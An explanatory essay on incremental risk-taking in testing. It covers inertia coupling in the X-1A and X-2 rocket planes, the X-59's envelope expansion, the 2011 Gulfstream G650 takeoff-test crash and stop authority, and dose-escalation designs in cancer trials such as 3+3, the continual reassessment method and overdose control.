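The X-1A was a longer version of the X-1 that carried more fuel, and Bell expected it to reach about Mach 2.5. *Wild Ride in the Bell X-1A*, an account on Yeager's website, gives his top speeds in late 1953 as Mach 1.15 on 21 November, 1.5 on 2 December, 1.9 on 8 December and 2.44 on 12 December. The increases between flights grew from Mach 0.35 to 0.4 and then 0.54. After the third flight, Bell's engineers warned that the aircraft might become unstable above Mach 2.3. The Air Force team wanted to beat a rival's record before the fiftieth anniversary of powered flight on 17 December, and flew a maximum-performance profile on 12 December.

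Soon after Yeager cut the engine, the X-1A began to roll to the right, and full opposite controls did not slow the roll. After eight to ten rolls, the aircraft stopped upside down and then rolled left at more than a full turn per second. It fell about 50,000 feet in 70 seconds. The tumbling twice put eight times the force of gravity on the aircraft, according to NASA's *Yeager's Mach 2.44 Flight in the X-1A*, and Yeager's helmet cracked the canopy. He regained control at 25,000 feet. "Those guys were so right!" he said over the radio on the way down.

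NASA traced the loss of control to a fall in directional stability, which allowed inertia coupling. A milder form of the same instability appeared on two of the X-1A's altitude flights in 1954.

### How inertia coupling works

Directional stability is the tendency of the tail fin to swing the nose back into the wind, as a weathervane does. Let β be the sideslip, the angle by which the air arrives from one side, and let N_β be the fin's restoring moment for each unit of sideslip. If I_z is the aircraft's moment of inertia in yaw (turning the nose left or right), a disturbed nose swings from side to side at the natural frequency

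ω = √(N_β / I_z)

Now suppose the aircraft rolls. Rocket planes and early supersonic fighters had short, light wings and carried most of their mass along the fuselage. If the nose points slightly away from the direction of flight, the nose and tail circle around that direction as the aircraft rolls. Like the weights on a spinning dumb-bell, they tend to fly outward, which pushes the nose further off line. For a steady roll at rate p, ignoring damping, the sideslip obeys

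β″ + (ω² − kp²)β = (1 + k)pα′

α is the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from below, and the primes denote rates of change. The constant k depends on how the mass is distributed and is close to 1 for a long, thin aircraft. The bracket is the stiffness that remains to hold the nose straight. Without roll, it is the effect of the fin alone. It shrinks as the roll gets faster and reaches zero when p is about equal to ω. Beyond that, a small sideslip grows instead of dying away. The term on the right links yaw to pitch (raising or lowering the nose), so the motion soon spreads to all three axes. Pitch has a similar equation with its own natural frequency. Day (1997), in *Coupling Dynamics in Aircraft*, therefore defines inertia coupling as a divergence that begins when the roll rate equals the lower of the two frequencies.

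The critical roll rate changes with the flight conditions because the fin's restoring moment does:

N_β = C q S b

S is the wing area, b the wingspan and q the dynamic pressure. The coefficient C falls as the Mach number rises at supersonic speeds, and on these aircraft it fell further as the angle of attack rose. If an aircraft has a yaw frequency of 2 radians per second, its critical roll rate is about 115 degrees per second. If N_β drops to a quarter, the critical rate halves to about 57 degrees per second. Flying high protected the X-1's structure, but it also reduces q and therefore the critical roll rate.

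Whether a speed is safe therefore depends on how the aircraft is maneuvering. An aircraft may fly straight at Mach 2.5 without trouble but lose control in a turn at the same speed, because turning requires a roll and more lift, and more lift requires a higher angle of attack.

### The X-2's turn at Mach 3

The Bell X-2 was a swept-wing rocket aircraft built to reach Mach 3. Its engineers knew about inertia coupling, which William Phillips of the NACA had predicted in 1948. By 1956 it had affected the X-1A and X-3 research aircraft and destroyed two F-100A fighters during tests.

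They also had a simulator. Richard Day, the NACA's project engineer, connected a control stick and a screen to an analog computer and loaded it with measurements from the latest flight and estimates for the next speed. The pilot could then try out a flight condition before meeting it in the air. Pilots had made the small control movements needed to measure the aircraft's stability only up to Mach 2.4, so Day had to extrapolate for higher speeds. Day and Reisert (1959), in *Flight Behavior of the X-2 Research Airplane*, report that the most pessimistic extrapolations implied that between Mach 2.7 and 3.2 the aircraft would be stable at an angle of attack of about 2 degrees, but the pilot would lose control above about 4 degrees.

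Day's team told the pilots to keep the angle of attack low until they had slowed to Mach 2.4. Pete Everest did so in July 1956, when he reached Mach 2.87 and slowed to Mach 2.2 before turning for home.

Milburn Apt flew the X-2 on 27 September. According to NASA, the Air Force had delayed handing the aircraft to the NACA because it hoped to reach Mach 3 first. Apt had never flown a rocket aircraft, but Edwards AFB reports that he had done extensive inertia coupling tests in the F-100C and spent several hours in the X-2 simulator, and that NACA stability experts had briefed him.

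Apt followed the planned climb exactly, but the engine burned about 15 seconds longer than predicted. He reached Mach 3.20 at 65,500 feet and was farther than expected from the dry lake where he had to land. Slowing to Mach 2.4 in a straight line would have taken him farther still. He began a left turn about two seconds after the engine stopped. Day could not tell whether Apt feared missing the lake or doubted the simulator, as most pilots did at the time.

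The turn raised the angle of attack to 5 degrees, which weakened the aircraft's directional stability. The left bank kept growing, so Apt moved the ailerons, the control flaps on the wings, to roll right. On the X-2 this also swung the nose left. The rudder might have corrected the swing, but it was locked at supersonic speed. Air then struck the aircraft from the right and rolled it further left.

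A short calculation shows when this side effect overpowers the ailerons. Suppose an aileron deflection δ produces a rolling moment L_δδ and an unwanted yawing moment N_δδ, and sideslip produces a rolling moment L_ββ. The nose swings until the fin balances the unwanted yaw, at β = −N_δδ/N_β. The total rolling moment is then

L = δ(L_δ − L_βN_δ/N_β)

The ailerons work normally when N_β is large, because the second term is then small. If N_β falls below L_βN_δ/L_δ, the bracket changes sign and the ailerons roll the aircraft the wrong way. Apt was holding right aileron while the aircraft rolled left.

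This phase developed slowly, over about 17 seconds, until the roll rate passed the calculated critical rate of 1.35 radians per second (77 degrees per second) and inertia coupling began. A second later the X-2 was in a supersonic spin. Apt jettisoned the nose capsule at about 40,000 feet but could not get out of it, and he died when it hit the ground.

The simulator's main warning, not to raise the angle of attack before slowing down, was correct, but the simulator was not right in every detail. Wind-tunnel data that the NACA obtained after the accident implied that the X-2 should have been unstable above Mach 3.1 even at a low angle of attack. But it did not go out of control until about 20 seconds later, when the turn had raised the angle of attack and the ailerons had added unwanted yaw. Day and Reisert had to adjust two of the wind-tunnel values slightly to reproduce the flight.

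### Why counting only speed missed the danger

Apt's top speed of Mach 3.20 was only 11 percent above Everest's 2.87, a smaller step than the X-1A's last increase of 28 percent. But Everest had shown only that Mach 2.87 was safe in nearly straight flight at a low angle of attack. No one had flown the X-2 at Mach 3 and a 5-degree angle of attack, and the stability measurements ended at Mach 2.4. In a survey of flight-control problems, Weil (1961) warned that flight data can be dangerously misleading without careful interpretation, and Everest's safe return is a good example.

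When a hazard depends on several quantities, a series of flights at rising speed tests only one line through the envelope. Ten levels each of Mach number, angle of attack and roll rate make 1,000 combinations, too many to fly. A team can instead hold the speed constant, raise the angle of attack or the roll rate in small steps, and use a model to decide which combinations need the most care. The team also needs to plan a return that stays inside the tested region. Apt's instructions limited him to safe angles of attack, but the long engine burn made them hard to follow.

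Day found a related problem with the next rocket aircraft, the X-15, in the simulator before any pilot encountered it in flight. On descents from about 200,000 feet or more, the high angle of attack left the aircraft barely controllable, and uncontrollable if its automatic dampers failed. He traced the fault to the rudder below the fuselage, and the simulated aircraft became controllable without it. Wind-tunnel data for the aircraft without the lower rudder were sparse, so the first flight in that configuration, in October 1961, went only to Mach 4.3 to check them.

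### The X-59 since October 2025

NASA's X-59, which Lockheed Martin built to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, is a current example of envelope expansion. It first flew on 28 October 2025, at 230 mph and 12,000 feet. Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026) describes a long hold after that flight for maintenance and software upgrades. AIAA's *X-59 Low-Boom Aircraft Enters New Phase of Supersonic Flight Testing* (2026) reports that the team was still preparing for envelope expansion on 5 March 2026.

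After that the pace picked up. The aircraft reached 32,000 feet on 7 April 2026, and in flights on 10 and 14 April, according to NASA (2026), it reached 43,000 feet and speeds of about Mach 0.8 to 0.95. On 5 June it passed the speed of sound, reaching about Mach 1.1 at 43,400 feet. That was almost the same altitude as in April, so speed was the main thing that changed. AIN's *NASA’s X-59 Demonstrator Goes Supersonic* (2026) counts 16 flights in the 90 days up to 5 June.

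A week later, on 12 June, the X-59 reached Mach 1.4 at 55,030 feet, the conditions it was designed for. This was a larger step in both speed and altitude, though NASA (2026) records another flight in between, on 10 June. NASA (2026) also reports that the pilots have flown a range of manoeuvres at different speeds and altitudes, which tests combinations that a list of top speeds would leave out. In June NASA still planned to take the aircraft to its maximum of Mach 1.6 and 60,000 feet.

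## The Gulfstream G650 crash and who may stop a flight test

In 1947, three men chose how fast the X-1 would go on each flight, and Yeager exceeded the agreed limit on his first powered flight. Modern test programmes divide such decisions among more people and make most of them before takeoff. Gulfstream had many of these arrangements on paper when it tested its G650 business jet. One of the test aircraft crashed at Roswell, New Mexico, on 2 April 2011, killing all four people on board.

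### Decisions before the flight and during it

A flight test engineer and a test pilot write the test plan, which lists the test points and their order. They also help prepare a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious it is, and what the team will do about it. A safety review board then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017), which an industry body called the Flight Test Safety Committee wrote in response to the G650 crash, executives make this decision for any test with more than ordinary risk.

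Engineers turn the approved plan into test cards, which give the crew the procedure, target values and limits for each test. During the flight, a test conductor takes the pilots through the cards while engineers in a control room watch the measurements.

That leaves few decisions for the flight itself. The crew and control room staff decide whether to start the next test point or break off the current one, but they should not relax a limit or improvise a technique to get a result. The Flight Test Safety Committee wants every team member to be free to stop a test, and obliged to stop it if they doubt the safety margin. The team also agrees in advance on the words for stopping, because "abort" may end only the test point, while "terminate" may trigger a system that ends the whole flight.

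Some pauses are planned, such as control gates, where specialists check that the team has analysed earlier results before it starts tests that depend on them. An unexpected result calls for an unplanned pause. *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the G650, quotes the US Naval Test Pilot School's manual, which requires teams to stop until they have analysed and explained such a result. Teams take each step in a build-up because they predict it will be safe, and a surprise means that something in the prediction is wrong. Drug trials need the same rule, as became clear at Rennes in 2016, when staff gave other volunteers another dose after the first volunteer had fallen ill.

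The person responsible for delivering the aircraft on time should not be the one who can stop a test. A programme manager immediately sees how a pause delays the schedule, but never learns which pause prevented an accident. The Flight Test Safety Committee therefore recommends an independent safety officer who reports to upper management and can stop testing.

### Takeoff speeds the G650 could not meet

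At Roswell, Gulfstream was measuring how much runway the G650 needed if an engine failed during takeoff. The crew accelerated, pulled the right engine back to idle at a set speed, then raised the nose and climbed away. The critical number was V2, the speed the aircraft should reach by a height of 35 feet. A lower V2 means a shorter takeoff, and Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off in 6,000 feet.

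Gulfstream set its target V2 at the legal minimum, which was 1.13 times a reference stall speed. It then worked backwards to the speeds for leaving the ground and raising the nose, using differences measured on an older jet, the G550. This method had worked on an earlier programme, where the aircraft's own performance would have allowed a V2 slightly below the legal minimum. The FAA had since changed the formula, and Gulfstream did not check whether the G650 could fly as slowly as the minimum allowed. The company's simulations after the accident gave a V2 of 150 knots for the conditions of the last takeoff, 15 knots above the crew's target of 135.

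The low speeds also brought the wing closer to a stall. The lift coefficient a wing needs to support a given weight is inversely proportional to the square of its speed. The target speed for leaving the ground was 132 knots, and the corrected one was 140. At 132 knots, the wing therefore needed (140/132)², or about 1.12, times the lift coefficient it would have needed at 140, which required a higher angle of attack.

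In the tests, the G650 kept exceeding V2, its target speed at 35 feet. In February 2011 a team spent a day trying to fix this with piloting technique. The best method was an abrupt pull of 70 to 75 pounds on the control column, at the limit of what the regulations allow. The aircraft was still about 3 knots too fast, and the permitted error was 2 knots. When the lead flight test engineer remarked that pulling harder would make things worse, the pilot agreed, "unless you make your V2 faster". The NTSB found that Gulfstream never formally considered that suggestion.

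### The stall angle near the ground

A wing stalls when its angle of attack is so high that the air no longer follows its upper surface. Close to the ground, this happens at a lower angle. At the flap setting used for the last takeoff, the G650 stalled at 14.7 degrees when away from the ground. To predict the stall angle near the ground, Gulfstream at first subtracted 2 degrees, based on wind-tunnel tests and earlier aircraft. In March 2011 the lead engineer reduced this correction to 1.6 degrees, which gave a predicted stall angle of 13.1 degrees, but the wing actually stalled at 11.2 degrees.

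The engineer appears to have assumed that a wing's maximum lift is the same near the ground as in free air. The NTSB found that some technical literature supported this assumption and some contradicted it.

The same error meant that the stall warning would come too late. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had been interrupting some takeoff tests. The lead engineer and the chief flight test engineer raised its threshold from 11.6 to 12.3 degrees. They thought this left a margin of 0.8 degrees, but the new threshold was 1.1 degrees above the actual stall angle. Even the old threshold was 0.4 degrees above it.

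### Two rolls that Gulfstream explained away

The G650's right wing had already stalled twice near the ground, both times below the predicted angle:

| Date | Flight | Predicted stall angle | Actual stall angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2010 | 88 | 12.2° | 11.6° |
| 14 March 2011 | 132 | 12.2° | 11.0° |
| 2 April 2011 | 153 | 13.1° | 11.2° |

The prediction was higher for the last flight partly because of a different flap setting and partly because of the reduced ground correction.

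In November the crew was looking for the lowest speed at which the G650 could leave the ground. The pilot raised the nose 3 degrees past the target, and the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right. The other pilot pushed the nose down and they recovered. The team blamed the pilot for raising the nose too far, but that did not explain why the aircraft had rolled at an angle of attack that should have been safe. The team repeated the test immediately and later required recent practice or build-up manoeuvres. At a briefing later that month, the pilot showed that the angle of attack had peaked at 11.5 degrees, but no one considered whether the wing had stalled early.

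In March the G650 again rolled 8 degrees to the right, this time with one engine at idle. The pilots at first thought it had stalled, and the lead engineer worried that it had. But he and the senior test pilot then concluded that the wing could not have stalled, because the measured angle was about 11.5 degrees and the predicted stall angle was 13. They blamed a sideways disturbance, made worse because the yaw damper, which steadies the nose, was switched off. Their reasoning was circular, because they used the predicted stall angle to dismiss a roll that was evidence against that prediction.

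Gulfstream did stop the one-engine takeoffs, but only until the yaw damper was back in service. Howard and Donovan, a Gulfstream pilot and a flight test engineer, point out in a later presentation, *A Tragic First*, that the company took corrective action after each roll. They concede that it did not recognise the value of the aerodynamic data until after the accident.

Gulfstream had analysed similar rolls thoroughly on two earlier jets. Its chief test pilot suggested that the FAA's participation in those flights might have been the reason. The earlier incidents had also ended worse, one with a wingtip on the runway and the other with a hard landing. A quick recovery is weak evidence of how close a crew came to disaster, but it can make a long investigation seem unnecessary.

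### The takeoffs on 2 April

The day before the accident, the lead engineer told the team to abort a takeoff if pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon, reached 11 degrees early on. He had also lowered the initial pitch target for this flap setting from 10 degrees to 9, partly to stay clear of the angles at which the aircraft had rolled. With its nose lower, the aircraft had to go about 4 knots faster to leave the ground, but no one raised the target speeds.

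The 11-degree limit was a poor stopping rule. It was not on the test cards. The aircraft had to pitch up beyond 11 degrees at some point in the climb, and Gulfstream's pilots and engineers had different ideas about when the restrictions on pitch stopped applying. No one in the control room, a trailer on the airfield, had the job of monitoring the limit. The head of the performance group, who was in the trailer, thought the lead engineer was doing so. The lead engineer was on board, running the test and monitoring the flight control system at the same time. The limit did not meet Demsher's rule at Edwards that a safety instruction must state who acts and when.

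The crew made 11 takeoffs that morning before the last one, all 4 to 12 knots above the target speed. To reduce the excess, the pilots paused for less and less time at 9 degrees before raising the nose further. The aircraft then climbed to 35 feet sooner and had less time to accelerate, but its angle of attack was higher while it was still close to the ground. The team was in effect running an unplanned build-up in angle of attack while everyone watched the speed, which was only part of the hazard, as it had been with the X-2.

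On the tenth takeoff, with both engines running, the nose passed 9 degrees before the wheels left the runway and reached 11 degrees half a second afterwards. An engineer in the trailer radioed that the pitch was "a little high". The pilot explained that they were trying to catch the target speed, and testing continued. The NTSB thinks a brief pause at about 11 degrees probably prevented a stall.

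On the eleventh takeoff, with one engine at idle, the aircraft was 9 knots above its target speed when it reached 35 feet. It had left the ground at 135 knots, only 1 knot below that target, and gained 10 knots in the 8.5 seconds it took to climb to 35 feet. This should have raised doubts about the target, but the pilot proposed a shorter pause instead.

On the twelfth takeoff he did not pause at all. The angle of attack passed 11 degrees, and about a tenth of a second later the right wing stalled. The stick shaker started 1.7 seconds after that, and the wingtip hit the runway within another half second. Full opposite control input could not lift the wing. The G650 left the runway, struck a concrete structure and caught fire. The impact was survivable, but smoke and fire killed all four people on board.

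No one can react in a tenth of a second, so the 11-degree limit could not have prevented the crash on this takeoff. But the team could have used it to stop testing two takeoffs earlier, when the nose reached 11 degrees and the aircraft was still under control.

### When the evidence was sufficient to stop

Gulfstream's clearest go/no-go mistake was resuming one-engine takeoffs after the roll of 14 March. By then it had recordings of two stalls, from which the NTSB later calculated that flying close to the ground lowered the stall angle by up to about 3.5 degrees. Subtracting 3.5 from the free-air stall angle of 14.7 degrees gives 11.2, the angle at which the wing stalled on 2 April. The exact match is partly luck, since the earlier flights used a different flap setting, but even a rough calculation would have shown that the stick shaker was set to activate at too high an angle.

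Gulfstream knew from February that its most aggressive technique could not achieve the target V2. The NTSB concluded that the company had enough information before the accident flight to know that it needed to raise the V2 speeds. It added that the tests could have been safe with correct takeoff speeds, even without an accurate stall angle.

Investigators did these calculations after the accident, when they knew what to look for. But to decide to stop, Gulfstream only had to treat the roll as unexplained, not find the right explanation. Both pilots and the lead engineer had suspected a stall on the day of the roll.

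The people with the most authority to stop the tests knew little about the problem. About 30 people had attended the safety review board in October 2010, but the board did not meet again after either roll. The vice president in charge of the G650 had not heard about the rolls. The vice president of flight operations, who co-chaired the board, did not know that engineers had changed the stall estimate and the shaker setting. Gulfstream had created the post of chief safety officer in 2000 and abolished it two years later because, according to a senior vice president, the officer did not have enough work. The FAA had no formal authority over the company's own development flights.

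### The certification schedule

Gulfstream had five years, until 28 September 2011, to certify the G650 under the rules in force when it applied. If it missed that date, the plane would have to meet newer safety rules. The company had also publicly promised certification by the third quarter of 2011. In July 2010 the FAA asked Gulfstream to allow more time, and on 31 March 2011, two days before the crash, the agency wrote that the pace had proved unrealistic. On 1 April Gulfstream presented a schedule that called for submitting the takeoff and landing tests for FAA review on 23 April. The head of the flight test engineering group did not think that was achievable.

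A director told investigators that management avoided extending the schedule because people would then "take it a little bit easier". The lead engineer was planning and running the takeoff tests, analysing the data and writing the reports. About a week before the accident, he finished a draft report on the lowest speeds at which the G650 could leave the ground. Its data could have exposed the error in V2, but the group that set the takeoff speeds did not review the draft until a month after the crash. A control gate would have delayed the next tests until the group had reviewed it.

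Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed. It acknowledged, however, that its ambitious schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions or point out odd behaviour by the aircraft, which comes close to conceding that the pressure did contribute. AINonline (2012) reported that the NTSB's chairman, Deborah Hersman, said "safety must always trump schedule".

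### What changed after the crash

The NTSB made ten recommendations. It asked the FAA to warn manufacturers that maximum lift may be lower near the ground, and asked the FAA and the Flight Test Safety Committee to write guidance on running flight tests and managing their safety. It also wanted airport fire crews to know about high-risk tests in advance. It asked Gulfstream to commission an independent safety audit before its next major programme and to share what it had learned.

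In its reply to the investigators, *NTSB Recommendations A-12-59/A-12-60/A-12-61* (2014), the Flight Test Safety Committee said that it had asked manufacturers for their best practices and that the FAA had declined to co-author the request. The committee did not issue its guidance on test operations until 2017.

Gulfstream suspended the takeoff tests until December 2011. It replaced the old method of choosing takeoff speeds with a simulation, which took at least 125,000 runs to produce the final speeds. Engineers also ran the simulation before each takeoff and compared its prediction with the flight as it happened. If the aircraft behaved abnormally and they could not quickly find and correct the cause, testing stopped until they could explain it. The company changed the stall warning to account for height above the ground, and appointed a safety officer who reports to its president. It kept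 the 6,000-foot guarantee by increasing maximum takeoff thrust by 5 percent, which offset some of the takeoff distance added by the higher speeds. The FAA certified the G650 on 7 September 2012, almost a year after the original deadline.

Gulfstream also introduced a system for reporting incidents and unexpected results, which can restrict further tests during an investigation. Howard and Donovan find this difficult because unexpected results are part of the reason for testing. A team that stopped for every small deviation would never finish. Gulfstream later shared an audit checklist that companies can use to check whether their reporting systems distinguish anomalous test results from safety incidents. This distinction helps with paperwork, but each of the two rolls was both an anomalous result and a safety incident. A more useful criterion is whether the result contradicts a prediction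 that the next step depends on, as a roll below the predicted stall angle clearly does.

### Complacency in routine tests

Every new aircraft goes through some of the same dangerous tests, including flutter tests and dives to its highest speeds, and familiarity can make them seem safer than they are. *Flight Test Safety Risk Management* (Purvis, 2022), a presentation from the aircraft manufacturer Textron, calls the risk in envelope expansion and flutter tests "cookie cutter" because the test requirements largely define it. It warns teams not to apply old risk plans blindly or leave the analysis to the last minute. Gulfstream's hazard analysis for one-engine takeoffs rated an accident unlikely and did not mention a stall or an uncommanded roll, although both of its earlier jets had rolled in takeoff tests.

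Slides published by the Flight Test Safety Committee include a test pilot's maxim, "If you can't get the data… THAT's the data!", and list high-speed dives in the F/A-18E/F fighter among the examples. If a crew repeatedly fails to reach a planned test point, the failure may be evidence about the aircraft or the plan. At Roswell, missing the target 11 times in one morning was good evidence that the target was wrong.

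Complacency can also mean tolerating small excesses. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *SMS Policy and Objectives* (2022), a workshop tutorial, describes a hypothetical crew that exceeds a load limit on its test card by 0.2 g and decides to continue. The safety manager learns of it a week later from an overheard conversation. The excess may be harmless, but the crew has changed a limit that others set without giving anyone outside the aircraft a chance to object.

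One remedy is to schedule a pause even when testing is going well. Hashii and Thompson, in *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, suggest a "stop and consider" point between testing an aircraft to 80 percent of its design load and testing it to 100 percent. They also warn that repeating a difficult manoeuvre many times tires and frustrates the pilot, which makes an accidental overload more likely.

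Routine tests on aircraft already in service can also be dangerous. Several Hawker business jets have been involved in fatal crashes during post-maintenance stall tests. In January 2026, the NTSB responded by calling for formal test plans and defined pilot qualifications, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations for Hawker Stall Tests*.

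## Raising the dose in cancer trials

Flight test teams try to find out where flutter begins without reaching it. Doctors testing a new cancer drug, by contrast, usually raise the dose until it makes some patients seriously ill, then take a slightly lower dose into the next trials.

They accept this because of who the patients are and how the drugs work. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, describe the usual participants as people with late-stage cancer whose other treatments have failed. With traditional chemotherapy, the dose that works is close to the dose that harms, and researchers generally assume that a more toxic dose is also more effective. If this is right, a very low dose is also bad for the patient, who may have no time to try another treatment. Norris and Triska (2024), in *An Executable Specification of Oncology Dose-Escalation Protocols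 with Prolog*, point out that side effects also appear sooner than benefits. Doctors can therefore use side effects to set the dose without waiting to see whether the drug works.

The aim is to find the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen share of patients has a dose-limiting toxicity. The protocol defines this toxicity in advance, typically as a serious side effect that interferes with daily life and needs treatment. Trials often set the share between 20 and 35 percent, and some have gone as high as 40, according to *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019). At a target of 25 percent, doctors expect one in four patients given the "tolerated" dose to have a severe reaction.

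### The 3+3 rule

Most cancer trials have used a rule that Jaki and colleagues trace to a course held in Brussels in 1972. Doctors fix a series of dose levels, start at the lowest and follow these steps:

1. Treat three patients at the current level.
2. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, go up one level and return to step 1.
3. If one has, treat three more at the same level. If none of the new three has one, go up a level. Otherwise stop.
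4. If two or three of the first three have one, stop.

The maximum tolerated dose is then the level below the one where the trial stopped. In a common variant, doctors first make sure that six patients have received that lower dose with no more than one toxicity, and lower the dose further if necessary.

*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes a stomach cancer trial that combined a fixed dose of docetaxel with rising doses of 5-fluorouracil. None of three patients had a dose-limiting toxicity at 250 mg per square metre of body surface a day. At 500 mg, one of three had a severely inflamed mouth and fatigue, but three more patients had neither. At 750 mg, two of three had toxicities, so the doctors stopped and recommended 500 mg.

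Let p be the chance that a patient has a dose-limiting toxicity at the current level. The dose goes up in two cases. Either the first three patients all escape, which has probability (1−p)³, or exactly one of them has a toxicity and the next three escape. Any of the three could be the unlucky one, so the second case has probability 3p(1−p)² × (1−p)³. Together,

P(dose goes up) = (1−p)³ + 3p(1−p)²(1−p)³

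The chance of passing a dose level is about 0.91 when the toxicity risk p is 0.1, 0.49 when p is 0.3 and 0.17 when p is 0.5. The rule therefore tells a 10 percent risk from a 50 percent risk fairly well, but at 30 percent it is close to a coin toss. Mistakes also add up over several levels. If the first four levels each carry a 10 percent risk, the chance of passing all four is about 67 percent, so about a third of trials would stop on a dose that is probably too low.

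### What a cohort of three can show

When three patients have no toxicity, the true risk can still be high. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the risk at which three clean results in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1−p)³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Three patients without a toxicity are thus compatible with a risk of up to 63 percent. Six such patients lower the bound to 39 percent, and 29 are needed to bring it below 10 percent. The 3+3 rule also lets the dose go up after one toxicity in six patients, when the bound is 58 percent. Results that stop the trial are just as imprecise. Jaki and colleagues calculate that if two of six patients have a toxicity, the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk runs from 4 to 78 percent.

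Cohorts this small can guide the dose only because the toxicities doctors are looking for are common. Such small cohorts provide almost no protection against rare toxicities. If a drug kills one patient in 100 at every dose, there is a 74 percent chance that no one in a 30-patient trial will die from it.

### Modified Fibonacci steps

The 3+3 rule determines when to raise the dose but not by how much. Many protocols take their dose levels from a "modified Fibonacci sequence". In the true Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it, and the ratio of each number to the one before it approaches about 1.62. The modified version multiplies the dose by 2, then 1.67, then 1.5, and by 1.33 at every later step. A trial that starts at 10 mg would then test about 20, 33, 50, 67 and 89 mg.

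The first dose, which doctors derive from animal tests, is usually far below the harmful range, so big early steps spare patients from doses too low to help. Small later steps limit the overshoot to about a third. But the steps shrink on a fixed schedule, however far the dose is from the limit. If the right dose is 100 times the first one, the sequence takes 14 steps to reach it, whereas doubling takes seven.

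Trials have also used the term "modified Fibonacci" loosely. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, compared the doses in 81 trials that claimed to follow the sequence. The typical trial came close, with median ratios between successive doses of 2, 1.5 and then about 1.33. But by the twelfth level, one trial had reached 2,048 times its starting dose, the amount that doubling at every step produces, while the sequence reaches 49 times. Penel and Kramar want researchers to drop the term and list the doses instead.

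### The continual reassessment method

Under the 3+3 rule, doctors look only at the results from the current dose. The continual reassessment method, introduced in 1990, fits a curve of risk against dose to the results from all patients so far. The next patients get the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

The method starts with a guess at the risk for each level. In a common version, if α_k is the guess for level k, the model is

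p_k = α_k^exp(a)

A single number, a, moves the whole curve. At a = 0 the risks equal the guesses, a positive a lowers them all and a negative a raises them all. Before the trial, a has a bell-shaped probability distribution g(a) centred on zero. After t_k toxicities among n_k patients at each level, Bayes' rule gives

f(a | data) ∝ g(a) × ∏ p_k^t_k (1 − p_k)^(n_k − t_k)

Wages and Petroni (2018), in *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials*, work through an example with five levels, a target of 25 percent and cohorts of two. The first two patients receive the lowest dose and have no toxicity. If a is 0, the risk at that dose is 8 percent, and two clean results have a probability of 0.92², or 0.85. If a is −0.5, the risk is 22 percent and the probability only 0.61. The clean results therefore shift weight towards the safer curves, and all the estimates fall, including those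 for doses that nobody has taken:

| Estimated risk (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 8 | 16 | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| After two clean patients at level 1 | 6 | 13 | 21 | 31 | 42 |
| After two more at level 2 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 27 | 38 |

Wages and Petroni report the 21 and 27 percent figures, and the other updated values are approximations from the same curve. After the first cohort, level 3 is closest to the target, but the next patients receive level 2 because a rule forbids skipping untested levels. After the second cohort, level 4 is closest, and the same rule limits the next patients to level 3. The dose stays at level 3 after one toxicity in four patients there.

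A trial in leukaemia shows why such a rule is needed. Wheeler and colleagues describe how doctors tested the drug ssHHT at 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 mg per square metre a day, with a target toxicity rate of 33 percent. After three patients had no toxicities at the lowest dose, the model's recommended dose was the highest, a twelvefold jump. The doctors refused and gave 3 mg, which was still a sixfold jump and skipped the untested 1 mg dose. One of three patients had a toxicity at 3 mg. The next 12 received 5 mg, and four of them had toxicities, so the trial settled on 5 mg. It found a dose close to its target with 18 patients, but only because the doctors overruled the model at the start.

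A second common safeguard is coherence. *On the coherence of model-based dose-finding designs* defines a coherent design as one that never raises the dose immediately after a patient has had a toxicity (*On the coherence of model-based dose-finding designs for drug combination trials*).

The continual reassessment method meets this condition if the trial starts at the dose initially guessed to be at the target. If the trial starts lower, as most do, its designers have to either check by simulation that the condition holds or add it as a separate rule.

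A committee of doctors and researchers makes the go/no-go decision, using the model's output only as advice. In a trial of the drug rViscumin, the committee's judgement mattered a great deal. Patients received the drug one at a time, and the eleventh, at 4,000 ng per kg, was the first to have a dose-limiting toxicity, severe weakness. Much later, patient 26 had a severe rise in liver enzymes at 4,800. The committee then reviewed the eleventh patient's case, decided that the weakness should not count as dose-limiting because it had passed within a day, and gave patient 27 a higher dose of 5,600. The trial ended with 5,600 as the recommended dose.

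Burnett and colleagues treat this as a strength of the method, since the model can re-estimate the risks when someone corrects the data. But the committee raised the dose straight after a toxicity, and corrected the data just when the correction favoured a higher dose. Gulfstream's team also had reasons for discounting the G650's two rolls. The rViscumin decision turned out better, but the risk at the recommended dose was still uncertain. There were three toxicities in 37 patients, and the 95 percent interval for that risk ran from 6 to 44 percent.

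### Overdose control and the interval design

The continual reassessment method treats a dose that is slightly too high as no worse than one that is slightly too low. Escalation with overdose control gives more weight to the first error. Let ξ be the unknown maximum tolerated dose and α a limit that the team chooses, often 25 percent. The next patient gets the highest dose x for which

P(ξ < x | data) ≤ α

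*Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) explains this limit as a ratio of penalties. Suppose the penalty is 1 − α for each milligram above ξ and α for each milligram below it. Raising the dose x slightly then changes the expected penalty in proportion to (1 − α)P(ξ < x) − αP(ξ > x), which simplifies to P(ξ < x) − α. The expected penalty is therefore lowest when P(ξ < x) = α. At α = 0.25, the method penalizes an overdose three times as heavily as an equal underdose.

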